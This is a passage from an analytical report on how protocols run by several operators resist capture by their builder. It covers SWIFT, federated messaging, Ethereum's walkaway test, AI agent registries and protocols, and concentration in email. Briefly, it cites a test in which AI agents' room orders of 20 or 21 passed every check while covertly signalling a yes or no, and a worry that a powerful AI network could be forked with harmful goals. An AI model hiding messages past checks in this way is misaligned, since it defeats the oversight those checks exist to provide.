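Interoperability can also help the operators. *From Centrality Discounts to Centrality Premia* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) models two platforms that set a separate price for each user. Without interoperability, both platforms offer discounts to well-connected people, because each one who joins draws in friends and keeps them from the rival. With interoperability, users can reach their friends from either platform, so the platforms have less reason to compete for anyone. Once the degree of interoperability exceeds the degree to which the services substitute for each other (both measured from 0 to 1), well-connected people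 pay more than others.

If everyone is equally well connected, interoperability raises prices and profits in this model. With illustrative values of 0.5 for substitutability, 0.2 for the network effect and zero for running costs, the price rises from 27% of what the first unit of service is worth to a user in a closed market to 38% with full interoperability. Users are exactly as well off either way, so the platforms keep the whole gain. Full interoperability leaves users about 11% worse off if substitutability is 0.7, and about 20% better off if it is 0.2. Instances of one protocol are likely to be close substitutes, so the potential loss to users is a real concern for federations.

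This result doesn't overturn the exit model, which holds the rival's terms fixed. The limit of 10 applies to how far one operator can fall behind its rivals, so it gives no protection if they all get worse together. The closed market that Li and colleagues start from also has two evenly matched platforms, and their assumptions keep network effects too weak to push everyone onto one. Opening the network looks much better when compared with a market that a single operator has already won.

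### Complaining, leaving and forking

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members of a declining organisation can leave (exit) or try to change it from inside (voice). He noticed that exit, which economists tend to favour, can weaken voice. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* retells the example of Nigeria's railways, which kept performing badly despite competition from trucks. The businesses most likely to complain had switched to trucks, and the railway's managers barely cared about the lost revenue because the state subsidised the railway. According to Washington Monthly, Hirschman even thought that a "lazy monopoly" might want its loudest critics to be able to leave.

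Partial interoperability could have this effect. Suppose a few privacy-minded users have already moved most of their contacts and would keep 80% of their contact value if they left, while everyone else would keep 20%. The privacy-minded users will tolerate a worsening of terms of up to 30, and the rest up to 90. If the operator worsens its terms by 50, it keeps most of its users but loses the privacy-minded ones, who would have organised the protest.

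Members' voice gets much of its force from the possibility of exit. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats leaving as costly and lets an organisation's leaders prevent it by choosing a better policy. Speaking up is also costly, but it gives members a share of what everyone saves when nobody leaves. Members who can't credibly threaten to leave therefore have little bargaining power.

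A fork, in which dissenters take the code and continue separately, is the collective form of exit. If all of a user's contacts left at the same moment, that user would lose 10 by leaving instead of 90, and the difference of 80 is the loss caused by failing to coordinate.

Suppose each shipping line gains 20 a year from every other line it can trade with, or 120 in all. The builder's rules cost each of the other six lines 60, and moving to a fork costs 10. One line's choice then depends on how many others have already moved:

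| Other lines already on the fork | Value of staying | Value of joining the fork |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −10 |
| 1 | 40 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 | −40 | 90 |

All six would be better off on the fork, with 90 each instead of 60. But a line gains by moving only after two others have moved, so none wants to go first or second. The lines could solve this by each pledging to move if four others do. Such a pledge would be much harder to arrange among millions of strangers on a social network than among seven companies that know one another.

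The fork also needs programmers. Nottingham warns that the cost of maintaining a fork can leave users of open-source software under the control of whoever runs the original. The port also has to recognise the new register, because a berth is worthless if the harbour master ignores the register it was sold on.

### When a state uses the hub

Farrell and Newman argue that states, as well as operators, exploit control of a network. Companies build networks with a few heavily used hubs because that is efficient. Governments can then use the hubs to watch an enemy (the panopticon effect) or shut it out (the chokepoint effect), provided they have legal or physical power over the hubs and domestic laws that let them use it.

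Their main example is SWIFT, which carries payment instructions between banks. In the early 1970s the bank now called Citibank was developing its own messaging system, and European banks and American competitors feared becoming dependent on it. They formed SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973 and put its headquarters near Brussels, away from the rivalry between New York and London. In 1997 the European Commission ruled that SWIFT was a monopoly and had to admit a wider range of members. This openness made SWIFT harder to avoid, because more institutions came to depend on it. By 2016 some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries used it.

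In 1992 an international body fighting money laundering asked for SWIFT's records, and SWIFT refused. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT. The subpoenas were hard to resist because SWIFT kept a full copy of its records in Virginia, and for years it secretly supplied data on terrorist financing. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, banned SWIFT from serving Iranian banks on its sanctions list. In 2018 the United States wanted Iranian banks cut off again, and the European Union objected. SWIFT cut off key banks anyway and said publicly that it did so to keep the financial system stable.

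The SWIFT cooperative protected the banks from Citibank but not from governments. Farrell and Newman studied only two networks in detail, SWIFT and the Internet, to test whether their theory was plausible, so their cases don't show how often states succeed in exploiting such networks. In the Internet case, the United States could collect data from its technology companies but had few legal means of making them cut off other countries.

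Running seven instances in seven countries would remove the single hub. The events of 2018 suggest that this may not be enough, because a state can also threaten operators based elsewhere, and every shipping line needs access to dollars. Foreign Affairs' *The Weaponized World Economy* adds that other powers now have chokepoints of their own, so several governments could apply pressure at once.

### Do federated protocols stop improving?

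Moxie Marlinspike, who led the encrypted messaging app Signal, made the best-known case against federation. In *Reflections*, Marlinspike (2016) argued that once many parties run a protocol, nobody can change it quickly. Engineers had been trying for 20 years to move the Internet to a second version of its basic protocol, with limited success. Email still had no end-to-end encryption, which stops operators from reading messages, while WhatsApp gave it to over a billion users with one software update. XMPP allows extensions, but a feature such as video works only if the software at both ends supports it.

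Marlinspike also thought federation gave little protection in practice. Users gather around one provider, so someone who runs a private mail server still exchanges almost every message with a Gmail user. Phone numbers had also made it easier to leave a central service, because a new app can find a user's friends in the phone's address book. And if the service publishes its code, dissenters can run their own version.

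Matrix's *On privacy versus freedom* (2020) is a reply to Marlinspike from the developers of a federated messaging protocol. It concedes that reaching the same set of features took about six times as long with Matrix as with the team's earlier centralised system, and that many users had gathered on the project's own server. The developers said they could now release new features as fast as centralised rivals. The one exception they named was turning on end-to-end encryption by default, which is awkward because encryption was Marlinspike's main example.

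The Matrix developers' better argument is that Matrix users can change server, or the country their server is in, and keep talking to everyone, whereas someone who distrusts a central app has to persuade every friend to install another one. In the exit model, an address book lowers S, but r stays low until the friends have moved. The developers added that relying on Signal means trusting its future managers as well as its present ones.

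Other replies dispute the claim that change needs a central service. *An Objection to ‘The ecosystem is moving’* accuses Marlinspike of choosing examples that suit his argument. It argues that even if the protocol that carries web pages stood still, the Web kept developing on top of it. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein (2016) argued that fast change needs only one source of automatically updated software. He is right that many operators could run such software, but whoever signed the updates would have a way to capture the system.

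Marlinspike accepted that a frozen protocol also protects users from bad changes, but thought the drawbacks of freezing outweighed this benefit. He may well be right about consumer apps. A register of berths, however, doesn't have to keep up with new video features, and delay helps protect the lines if the builder tries to slip in a new tie-break rule. They would still need a quick way to repair security holes.

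Matrix hasn't been successful enough to settle the matter. The Linux news site LWN reported from a 2025 conference that Matrix's project lead, Matthew Hodgson, still hoped for mainstream adoption and discussed past missteps in pursuing it.

### Sceptics about usability and scale

O'Reilly's *AI Sovereignty and the Architecture of Participation* holds that Mastodon and Bluesky, which tried to rebuild Twitter with better governance, fell short of their hoped-for scale. It mentions the usual explanations, that Mastodon was never easy enough to use and that Bluesky was less federated than it looked, but puts more weight on the general lesson that copying a captured service with better rules rarely works.

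Neither Mastodon nor Bluesky is small by ordinary standards. *Navigating Decentralized Online Social Networks* (Jeong, Ng and colleagues, 2025) gives about 15 million registered accounts for Mastodon by 2024 and more than 25 million users for Bluesky late that year, though registrations overstate regular use. There are real usability problems. For example, people who change Mastodon servers can keep their connections, but their old posts may not appear on the new account.

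Scale matters most where users want to reach everybody. The berth protocol needs only seven shipping lines and a port to succeed. The failure of federated protocols to displace Twitter is therefore weak evidence against a protocol among known companies, though it is stronger evidence against one meant for the general public.

O'Reilly's other point applies to both. An openly published AI model gives little independence if it runs on three companies' servers, because adapting a model is much easier than building data centres.

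Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* asks who would pay for the computing power in a federation of community-run AI systems, who would set the standards, and who would settle disputes. It also questions whether such communities could stop an organised minority from taking over. It concludes that communities can't do these things by voluntary agreement because they lack the money, skills and legal authority.

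That conclusion is too strong as a general rule. SWIFT's founders paid for a shared system and agreed its standards voluntarily. The Cosmos Institute itself praises the farmers of eastern Spain, whose local associations have shared irrigation water for close to a thousand years and settle disputes through a tribunal in Valencia. In both cases the members had a lot to lose and could contribute. Shipping lines resemble them more than a loose online community does, but the lines would still need to decide who pays and who settles disputes before any arise.

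### What observation could settle

Data from running networks can test several of these arguments, but simple comparisons can mislead. Quelle and colleagues found that when one of a person's contacts moved to Bluesky, 62% of the apparent influence on that person came from friends already being alike. Unused power is even harder to observe, because an operator that could exploit its users but hasn't yet done so looks much like one that can't.

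| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Network effects are what concentrates users | The largest operator's share falls once networks connect | Its share stays high although users can reach everyone from any operator |
| The threat of exit restrains operators | Users leave after terms worsen, and sooner where contacts and identity carry over | Users stay even where leaving is cheap |
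| Interoperability softens competition (Li and colleagues) | Prices rise after rival services connect | Prices stay level or fall |
| Federated protocols freeze (Marlinspike) | Important changes take years to reach most instances | Most instances adopt them about as fast as central services do |
| Forks fail for lack of coordination | Forks thrive mainly when a large group commits in advance | Forks begun by one or two members often overtake the original |
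| States exploit hubs (Farrell and Newman) | Governments press operators of hubs within their reach, and have less success with dispersed networks | Dispersed networks give way just as easily |

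## Requirements for a protocol that its own builder cannot capture

A protocol's builder may go bankrupt or lose interest and disappear, or it may stay and use its position against the other participants. A protocol that can survive without its builder may still be vulnerable to a hostile one, so a design needs a test for each case.

### If the builder disappears or turns hostile

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin calls the disappearance test the "walkaway test". Ethereum is a blockchain (a shared record that many separately run computers keep in agreement) that can also run programs. In the version of the test Buterin gave on January 1, 2026, programs built on Ethereum pass if "they keep running even if the original developers disappear" (quoted in Roberts, 2026, *Ethereum has long talked a big game*).

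Eleven days later Buterin applied the test to Ethereum. A program can't outlive its makers if the blockchain it runs on needs constant updates from a vendor, and Bitcoinist's *Buterin Puts Ethereum On Notice* reports that he counts Ethereum's core developers as a vendor. Ethereum should therefore be able to "ossify", or stop changing, without losing its value, though its developers may go on improving it. ForkLog reports that Buterin set seven conditions for this, including full resistance to quantum computers, so by its co-founder's account Ethereum did not yet pass the test.

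The Ethereum Foundation (2026), the non-profit that has looked after Ethereum since its early days, set a higher standard in its March Mandate. It wants Ethereum to "reliably function and evolve" even if the Foundation and today's core developers disappear. The berth register could run for years on its last version with no developers, but to evolve it would need people who know the code, have the authority to release a fix and get paid for the work.

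A protocol can pass the walkaway test even if its builder has far too much power. Seven instances that automatically install whatever the builder signs would keep trading on the last version if the builder vanished, but a hostile builder could rewrite their rules overnight. A protocol that is safe against a hostile builder is also safe against one that disappears, because a hostile builder can always walk away or threaten to.

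The shipping lines could run both tests as drills. For the disappearance drill, they would switch off instance one and suspend the accounts of the builder's staff for a month. During that month, the other six would have to record deals, admit a new member, replace a lost key and release a security fix. A weekend would be too short, because some dependencies appear only when a bill falls due or a certificate expires.

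For the hostility drill, they would copy the system and hire testers to attack the copy. The testers would get every password, key and committee seat that the builder holds. They would try to award the builder a berth that another line had won, alter an old deal, shut out a rival and read a private limit.

### Credible neutrality

The rules could still favour the builder, as the tie-break rule does, even if the testers find nothing wrong. Buterin (2020) proposed that a mechanism should be "credibly neutral", meaning that people should be able to see from its design alone that it doesn't discriminate for or against anyone in particular. The rule "Anyone who mines a block gets 2 ETH" meets this standard (miners earn coins by adding to the record), but a rule that gives 1,000 coins to Bob because he has written a lot of good code does not.

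A protocol's neutrality has to be credible because participants also base their decisions on what they expect others to do. A shipping line that thinks the rules are fair may still leave if it expects the others to lose faith in them. The rules must therefore be obviously fair, even to people with little expertise and even when somebody is campaigning against the system.

Buterin gives four rules for designing such a mechanism:

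- Don't write specific people or outcomes into it.
- Publish the code, and let anyone check that the system follows it.
- Keep it simple. With fifty interacting parameters, a designer can probably find settings that produce almost any result, but one or two leave little room to hide a favour.
- Don't change it often, because each change is a chance to help friends and hurt enemies using the latest information about both.

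The tie-break rule, under which the lower-numbered line wins, favours the builder, which knew it would be line one when it wrote the rule. The rule is public, simple and stable, and it names no company, but giving priority to line one has the same effect as naming the builder. Drawing lots would be neutral, provided no line could influence the draw.

An AI mediator does badly on simplicity, because nobody can look at a model with billions of parameters and see whom it favours. To limit this problem, each of the seven lines could have its own model propose deals, and a short published formula could choose among them, so that the builder's model would be only one source of proposals.

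Buterin doesn't think neutrality is enough. No mechanism is perfectly neutral. Mining, for example, favours people with cheap electricity. A neutral mechanism can also work badly, as critics say of patents. Some necessary jobs have no neutral formula for paying the people who do them. Blockchains have tended to pay miners well and developers poorly because it is easy to verify who has mined a block but hard to verify who has improved the software. Buterin would accept an imperfectly neutral arrangement for such jobs, preferably with a time limit.

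### Ten requirements and how to test them

Neutral rules protect the lines only if the builder can't bypass them. Each requirement in this table blocks one way the builder could capture the protocol, and each has a drawback.

| Requirement | Route it closes | Test | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open specification and licence | The builder relies on hidden features or declares rivals non-compliant | Outsiders build a working instance from the public documents alone | Precise documents take time; rivals can copy the work |
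| At least two independent implementations | One team issues a faulty or malicious release | Shut down every copy of one program and see whether trading continues | A second team; slower new features |
| Portable identity and history | Members stay because leaving would cost them contacts and records | Move a member off instance one while instance one refuses to help | Members must look after their own keys and backups |
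| No single admitter of members | The builder adds allies or strikes off rivals | A qualified applicant applies against the builder's wishes | Slow decisions; members may jointly keep newcomers out |
| No sole directory | The builder enters a false key for another line | Put a false key in one copy and see whether anyone accepts it | Key changes take longer |
| Updates and keys under the control of a threshold of operators | The builder changes every instance overnight | The builder signs a harmless update alone and tries to install it | Urgent fixes wait; several lines need staff who can read code |
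| Public logs | An operator alters or hides records | Show two auditors different records and see whether they notice | Outsiders may learn who deals with whom |
| Outside audit | The code or the AI model has a hidden bias | Plant a fault and see whether the auditors find it and can publish it | Fees; auditors see confidential material |
| Rules that the founders cannot change alone | The builder rewrites the specification or the voting rule | List everything that can change the rules and count who must agree | Deadlock over useful changes |
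| Diverse funding | The main funder sets the priorities | Remove the largest funder from next year's budget and see what is left | Fundraising; some members pay nothing |

The licence matters most when a protocol forks. The Ethereum Foundation requires projects it supports to pledge never to change their open licence. It also rejects "source-available" licences, which let people read the code but restrict how they use it. Without such a pledge, a builder that owned the copyright could release its next version under a closed licence and leave the other forks with ageing code.

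Two implementations are a useful minimum, but the proofs assume that no more than two of the seven instances are dishonest. If seven instances share two programs, at least four run the same one, and a malicious release of that program would make all of them dishonest. As with cloud companies, the lines would need four programs so that no more than two instances depend on any one of them.

An easier remedy is for every line to run both programs and sign a deal only if both approve it. As long as neither program can reach the signing key, a malicious release of one could halt trading but couldn't get a false deal signed.

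Somebody has to limit membership, so the lines can share that power but not abolish it. If admission takes five votes out of seven, the builder needs four other lines to bring in a friend but only two to keep out a rival. An outside appeal body would help the rival, though the lines would then have to trust that body.

The rule against changes by founders has to cover the rule itself, or the builder could first lower the threshold and then change whatever it liked. The rule also has to cover assets outside the code, such as the project's name, its web address and the account that publishes its software. A builder that owns the name can tell newcomers that the other six lines are running an unofficial copy.

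Two of the nine routes to capture remain largely open even if the lines meet all ten requirements. One is the default client, which can steer newcomers to instance one. The other is legal pressure, and countering it requires operators in several countries.

### An airline, three hotels and the AT Protocol

Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, asked whether AI agents could make business agreements over the AT Protocol, the system behind the social network Bluesky. The protocol divides a social network into parts that different organisations can run:

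- Identifiers. Each account has a permanent identifier that leads to its current signing key and to the server that holds its data. One kind of identifier relies on a directory, which keeps a history of signed changes. Another relies on a web address that the account holder controls, and keeps no history of old keys.
- Data servers. These store each account's signed records. Readers can check the signatures without trusting the server, and users can move to another server under the same identifier.
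- Relays. A relay collects new records from a list of data servers and merges them into one public stream.
- Indexing services. These turn the stream into threads and search results, because a data server doesn't know who has replied to its users.

Eberhardt and Habiba drew up six requirements for agreements between organisations, and the protocol has mechanisms for five: verifiable identity, signed shared records, published formats, acceptances tied to the exact version of an offer, and ways to discover partners. It lacks the sixth, control over who can read what. Anyone who can reach a relay can read everything on it, and deleting a record doesn't delete its copies.

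This gap matters in their main example, a hypothetical airline that needs 300 hotel rooms after a disruption. Three hotels offer 120, 100 and 80 rooms. The hotels compete, so none may see another's prices or learn how many rooms the airline still lacks. The shared record therefore splits into three private conversations, and only the airline can see all of them. Eberhardt and Habiba argue that the secrecy the businesses need would produce the same result under any other protocol.

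An airline's position here is harmless because it is entitled to know about its own bookings. The result is more worrying for a mediator that arranges other people's deals. If competitors won't show each other their limits, whoever searches for a deal among all of them becomes a hub, no matter how many organisations run the servers. Joint computation on secret data could avoid this for simple problems.

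The design needs no central escrow holder. Before accepting an offer of 120 rooms at 600 dirhams each, the airline sets aside 72,000 dirhams. It keeps the money aside until the hotel confirms or declines, even after the deadline, because a confirmation may be on its way. But a hotel that never answers can tie up the money indefinitely, because no third party can release it.

Operators keep some privileges. Whoever configures a relay decides which data servers it collects from, and so whose records its users see. A directory's operator can't forge a key change, because the account's recovery keys must sign it, but the operator of a sole directory could refuse to publish one. Organisations can host their own directory, but they must then agree on who runs it.

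The trial system that Eberhardt and Habiba describe gives its single operator the largest privilege. A program called the bridge holds the passwords that agents use to publish. It checks that it has an open session for an account, but not that the caller has permission to use that account. Whoever runs the bridge can therefore speak for every agent, so the arrangement fails both tests. In the proposed commercial version, each organisation would sign through its own gateway, which would remove this weakness, but nobody has built the gateways yet.

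### OpenAgenet and its Root

*OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026) describes a registry where AI agents and tools from different organisations can find and check one another. Xu works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Organisations called Registrars vet newcomers and send their applications to a service called the Root. The Root accepts or rejects each application and signs the accepted entries. Discovery services use the signed entries to answer searches. One Root and the services around it form a "trust domain".

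A committee can authorise or suspend Registrars and Discovery services by a threshold vote, which a blockchain records. This takes some power away from the Root's operator, but a new Registrar also needs a credential from the Root, so the Root can block a Registrar that the committee wants. The Root also has final authority over every entry and manages the shared tree of labels that people use to register and search. Rearranging the labels can change which companies a search finds.

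If the Root vanished, Discovery services could still answer searches from their existing entries, but nobody could register a new agent, replace a stolen key or withdraw a bad entry. If the Root turned hostile, its false entries would look genuine. Xu acknowledges this and adds that committee votes, careful key storage and audits reduce the risk but do not remove the need to trust the Root.

Xu leaves links between Roots for later work. These links would let trust domains interact, but each Root would keep its privilege within its own domain. Splitting a Root's signing key among several operators would do more to protect that domain's members.

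The public pilot is heavily concentrated so far. Of its two Registrars, the official one had registered 18,938 of the 22,088 entries (86%) and could accept entries in all 139 subject areas. The other, a test Registrar, could accept them in 23. Because this is a pilot, these figures are weak evidence of how a mature network would look.

### Three branches on one blockchain

Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, objects to AI agents that plan a task, carry it out and then judge their own work. Ruan proposes NetX, a system that borrows the separation of powers from constitutional government. One branch sets the rules for a task, and another does the work inside protected hardware. A third checks the result before anyone can use it and sends disputes to a judicial body, a "decentralised autonomous organisation" that works through software on a blockchain.

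This would stop a single agent from approving its own mistakes. However, the three branches share one blockchain, one digital token and the same kind of protected hardware. Anyone who controlled the blockchain could decide which rules, results and rulings entered the record. A flaw in the hardware could also affect all three branches.

Ruan works at the NetX Foundation, the builder in this case. To pass the hostility test, NetX would have to prevent the Foundation from changing the blockchain's software by itself or controlling its votes, and dividing tasks among agents does nothing to ensure that. The evidence is also thin, because the main example, a cross-border financial settlement, exists only as a design. Ruan accepts that the theory needs more work on when participants would regard the judicial body's rulings as legitimate.

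### What agent protocols leave out

The fourth design is a checklist. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, list six functions that a group of agents needs if it is to make decisions together:

1. Membership: admitting, removing and assigning roles to participants.
2. Deliberation: making and challenging arguments in an orderly way.
3. Voting: combining preferences, with a quorum.
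4. Dissent: keeping minority views in the final record.
5. Human escalation: passing decisions to people under stated conditions.
6. Audit: keeping a tamper-evident log from which others can reconstruct the decision.

They then read the specifications of five protocols. None fully provides any of the six functions.

| Protocol | Main purpose | Functions it partly provides |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connecting agents to tools and data | Audit |
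| A2A | Finding other agents and giving them tasks | Membership |
| ACP | Structured messages and bargaining | Membership, deliberation |
| ANP | Routing messages between agents | None |
| ERC-8004 | Identity and reputation records on Ethereum | Membership, audit |

None of the five was meant to govern a group, so the gaps aren't design errors. But if seven shipping lines built their register on A2A, someone, probably the builder, would have to add the voting rules. Kang and Diponegoro note that A2A allows extensions for such rules, but found none that dealt with governance. They expect the gap to narrow within 6 to 12 months.

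Kang and Diponegoro call their six functions sufficient for governance, but they aren't enough to prevent capture. In one of their sample messages, a moderator invites a new agent into the group with the endorsement of two others. Whoever controlled the moderator would have a lot of influence over who votes. The six functions also don't cover leaving with one's identity and records, or who runs the servers that count the votes.

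### Ending the founder's advantage on schedule

Each of these designs needs somebody to write the first version, pay for the first servers and invite the first members. Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, expects the people who create a decentralised AI network to have a privileged position "for a while" and to profit from it. That may be a fair reward for the risk they take, but nobody has to say when the privileged position will end.

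The Ethereum Foundation calls its approach "subtraction". It tries to do only the critical tasks that nobody else will do reliably, and to hand each one over once somebody suitable can take it. The Foundation acknowledges that several attempts to create other stewards for Ethereum died out, and that attempts elsewhere to build federations ended with one member dominating the rest. It also warns that temporary stages have often become permanent. Yet it sets no end date for its own plan, saying that subtraction will go on "however long this may take".

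In June 2026, the Ethereum Foundation announced that 54 people, about 20% of its staff, were leaving (*The EF's new structure*, 2026). A month later it listed Buterin as one of the four members of its board, which it describes as a security council that protects the Foundation's values (Ethereum Foundation, 2026). The staff cuts made the Foundation smaller, but they don't show that others have taken over its work or authority. Roberts thinks Ethereum still needs Buterin's leadership, and he blames the community's distrust of authority for its slow response to congestion and high fees.

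In a 2020 essay, Buterin suggests letting a founder's reward fade over time unless the members explicitly renew it. The same idea works for powers. Suppose the builder of the berth register has a special veto and one of seven votes, and decisions need five. The builder needs four allies to keep the veto if it lapses unless the members vote to renew it, but only two if it lasts until they vote to end it.

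A fixed date is safer than a milestone such as "when the network is mature", because the builder would probably have the most influence over whether the network had reached that milestone. A second team might not be ready by the date, so the lines could allow one extension by a vote of five.

A builder that can install code without anyone else's approval can remove any deadline written into the code. The builder should therefore never have that power, even in the first month. The lines could start by requiring the builder's signature and two others for every update, then move after a year to any five signatures. Some of the builder's advantages won't expire on a set date. For example, its engineers will know the system best for years unless engineers from the other lines regularly practise running and repairing it.

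### Who can repair it, and who can stop it?

All these measures make it harder for the builder to act alone, even when it has a good reason. Anatoly Yakovenko, co-founder of the rival blockchain Solana, disagreed with Buterin's aim of making Ethereum able to stop changing. ForkLog quotes him as replying that Solana shouldn't depend on any one person or group, but will die if it stops adapting to its users.

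*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes two problems that decentralised systems create for governments. An "accountability gap" exists when nobody can find the person responsible for a system. An "incapacitation gap" exists when the responsible person can't change or stop it. For example, Tornado Cash, an Ethereum program that hides where payments come from, kept running after a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison.

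The berth register would have no accountability gap, because seven known companies run it. Punishing the builder in court would change nothing in the register, but any three lines can stop all trade by refusing to sign. Authorities with power over three lines could therefore shut it down. This would help them stop the lines from breaking the law, but a government could also do it by bullying lines that had done nothing wrong.

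Repairs are harder than shutdowns. Suppose somebody finds a flaw that lets attackers steal berths. A central operator could fix it within the hour, while the lines have to collect five signatures from people who have read the new code. There are several compromises:

- An emergency pause. Any three lines could halt trading for, say, three days. This adds little danger, since three lines can halt it anyway. Giving the same power to the builder alone would be quite different, because it could stop the register just before a rival secured a valuable berth.
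- A lower threshold for urgent fixes. Four signatures are quicker to collect than five, but, as with berth sales, a single dishonest line could then help two conflicting fixes through and split the register.
- A shorter notice period. Ordinary changes might require 30 days' notice, so that members can object or leave, and urgent ones none. This keeps the threshold at five. The weakness is that somebody has to decide what is urgent, and the other lines may have to take the builder's word for it.
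- Emergency powers that expire. An urgent fix could lapse after two weeks unless five lines confirm it under the normal procedure. If they fail to agree, the old flaw returns, so they will be under pressure to confirm whatever they have.

Expiry also doesn't undo harm done while the powers are in force. A builder with emergency powers for one day could copy every private limit or reassign every berth. The lines should therefore restrict what the powers cover as well as how long they last. A power to pause trading does much less damage when misused than a power to edit the record.

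Goertzel worries that somebody could fork a powerful AI network by copying part of it and replacing its beneficial goals with harmful ones. He proposes splitting the part that guides the system's reasoning into secret shares on many machines, so that it works only while they cooperate. He admits that an authorised group could still misuse the network. The defence would also make it harder for honest dissenters to leave with a working copy, an option the Ethereum Foundation wants open licences to guarantee. The lines can safely allow forks because a copied berth register is harmless, but the builders of a very capable AI mediator would have to weigh the freedom to fork against the risk of a harmful copy.

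Cartels are the hardest case for the shipping lines, because the participants may be the wrongdoers. Forethought's warning about price-fixing applies to seven competitors with a private channel and a shared register. If all seven agree to divide up the market, the register will treat the deal as valid.

Hu and Rong suggest that the protocol itself should limit what participants can do, instead of relying on orders to a responsible person. The register could accept only a berth, a date and a price, so it would have no field for an agreement on freight rates. But permitted fields can carry hidden messages. In one of Eberhardt and Habiba's tests, an order for either 20 or 21 rooms passed every check while revealing a secret yes or no. The shipping lines could also agree on rates outside the register, for example by telephone.

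The protocol could also let a competition authority read the register. The authority couldn't block deals, but it could fine the lines afterwards. The drawback is that one public body would see all their dealings. If the authority also had a key that could block deals, it would become a privileged instance, and anyone who captured it would gain the same power over all seven lines.

Members could instead vote to expel a wrongdoer, with published reasons, a right of appeal and an end date for the ban. This might work against one criminal but could backfire against a cartel, because five colluding lines would not expel themselves and might well expel a sixth for undercutting them.

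Hu and Rong set four conditions for rules that a protocol enforces by its design: legitimacy, contestability, transparency and non-domination. A register that nobody could alter might be perfectly transparent, but a shipping line harmed by its rules would have no way to contest them. Buterin's 2020 essay offers a partial solution, which is to put disputed functions in a separate layer that members can abandon together if it goes wrong. The lines could treat a cartel-screening service this way and keep the basic register simple. But a cartel would be the first to abandon the service, unless the port refused berths to ships whose deals had not been screened. That would give the port, which the lines can't replace, a veto over every deal.

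## Measurements of networks already run by several operators

Several real networks, unlike the imaginary berth register, already depend on separately run instances. Email, the social network Mastodon and its rival Bluesky let anyone start an instance. Three others rely on a short list of operators: the logs that record website certificates, the servers that coordinate the anonymity network Tor, and the payment network Stellar. Researchers have measured concentration in most of these networks, and a few accidents have shown what happens when an important operator fails.

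### What to count

Most measurements start with where people keep their accounts or receive their mail. The website Are We Decentralized Yet? reduces such data to a score, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which economists use to judge competition. The index is calculated by squaring each operator's percentage share and adding the results. A monopoly scores 10,000 and a hundred equal operators score 100. Economists call a market below 1,500 unconcentrated and one above 2,500 highly concentrated.

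The score is accurate only if the researcher knows which servers have the same owner. An operator with 80% of all accounts adds 6,400 points, but it would add only 640 if it split them evenly across ten servers under different names and nobody noticed. The website therefore counts all the data servers of Bluesky's company as one operator, and combines mastodon.social and mastodon.online, which one organisation runs. Those links are public knowledge, but nobody can tell from a server's address who owns the company behind it.

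Server counts also miss influence over the specification, since a company could write every rule of a protocol without hosting any users. *Seeing the Politics of Decentralized Social Media Protocols* (Oshinowo, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses documentation and developer interviews to compare who has power over identity, over what people see and over infrastructure in four protocols. This takes more judgement than counting servers, but it can reveal a privileged instance that holds no accounts. For example, Bluesky's identity directory stores no posts, but almost every account depends on it.

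### Email

Every domain that receives email publishes an MX record, a public entry naming the server that accepts its mail. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, collected these records for about 659,000 popular domains on July 18, 2026. Berezin works for an email marketing firm and publishes the aggregate results daily. The share of popular domains running their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. Most of the others had outsourced the job, mainly to Google and Microsoft. The next largest provider, the mail-filtering firm Proofpoint, had 1.9%.

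Three other counts suggest how much the results depend on the choice of domains and method. *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (2020) covered popular domains and counted any that listed either company, even as a backup. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) followed 93,538 domains that had stayed popular for four years. *State of Email DNS 2026* (Rob, 2026) counted 30.3 million domains of every size for DNSArchive, which sells such data.

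| Measurement | Date of data | Google | Microsoft | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular domains, including backups | 2019 | – | – | about 24% |
| Domains that stayed popular (Liu and colleagues) | June 2021 | 28.5% | 10.8% | 39.3% |
| Domains of every size (Rob) | May 2026 | 12.0% | 9.6% | 21.6% |
| Popular domains, main server only (Berezin) | July 2026 | 21.8% | 16.8% | 38.6% |

Berezin compares the first and last rows and concludes that the two companies have gained about two percentage points a year. This is doubtful because the second row is already as high as the last. Comparing figures within one series is safer. Liu and colleagues found that Google's share rose from 26.2% to 28.5% and Microsoft's from 7.9% to 10.8% between 2017 and 2021, while the share of domains running their own server fell from 11.7% to 7.9%. Email has clearly become more concentrated, though probably by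 less than two points a year.

The two estimates of self-hosting, 22.4% and 7.9%, also differ mainly because of method. Berezin used only the names in the records, while Liu and colleagues also used scans that show how each server identifies itself when contacted. For example, gsipartners.com lists mailhost.gsipartners.com, which looks like the company's own server but is Google's. In one sample of 200 .com domains, each with a record that no other domain used, names alone identified the right provider for only 40%. The lower figure is therefore closer to the truth, at least for domains that stay popular.

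Even a correct MX record identifies only the first service to receive a domain's mail. Mail for zoom.us arrives at Proofpoint's filters and then probably goes on to Google, according to *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026). GoDaddy resells Microsoft's service under its own name, and Rob calculates that counting those domains as Microsoft's would raise Microsoft's share from 9.6% to more than 14%. Counting domains also doesn't show how many people use each provider, because a bank with 50,000 mailboxes counts the same as a flower shop with one.

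Email scores roughly 800 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index according to Berezin's figures, a level economists would call unconcentrated. However, the index was designed for questions about prices. How many others have to follow when one company makes a decision matters more for capture.

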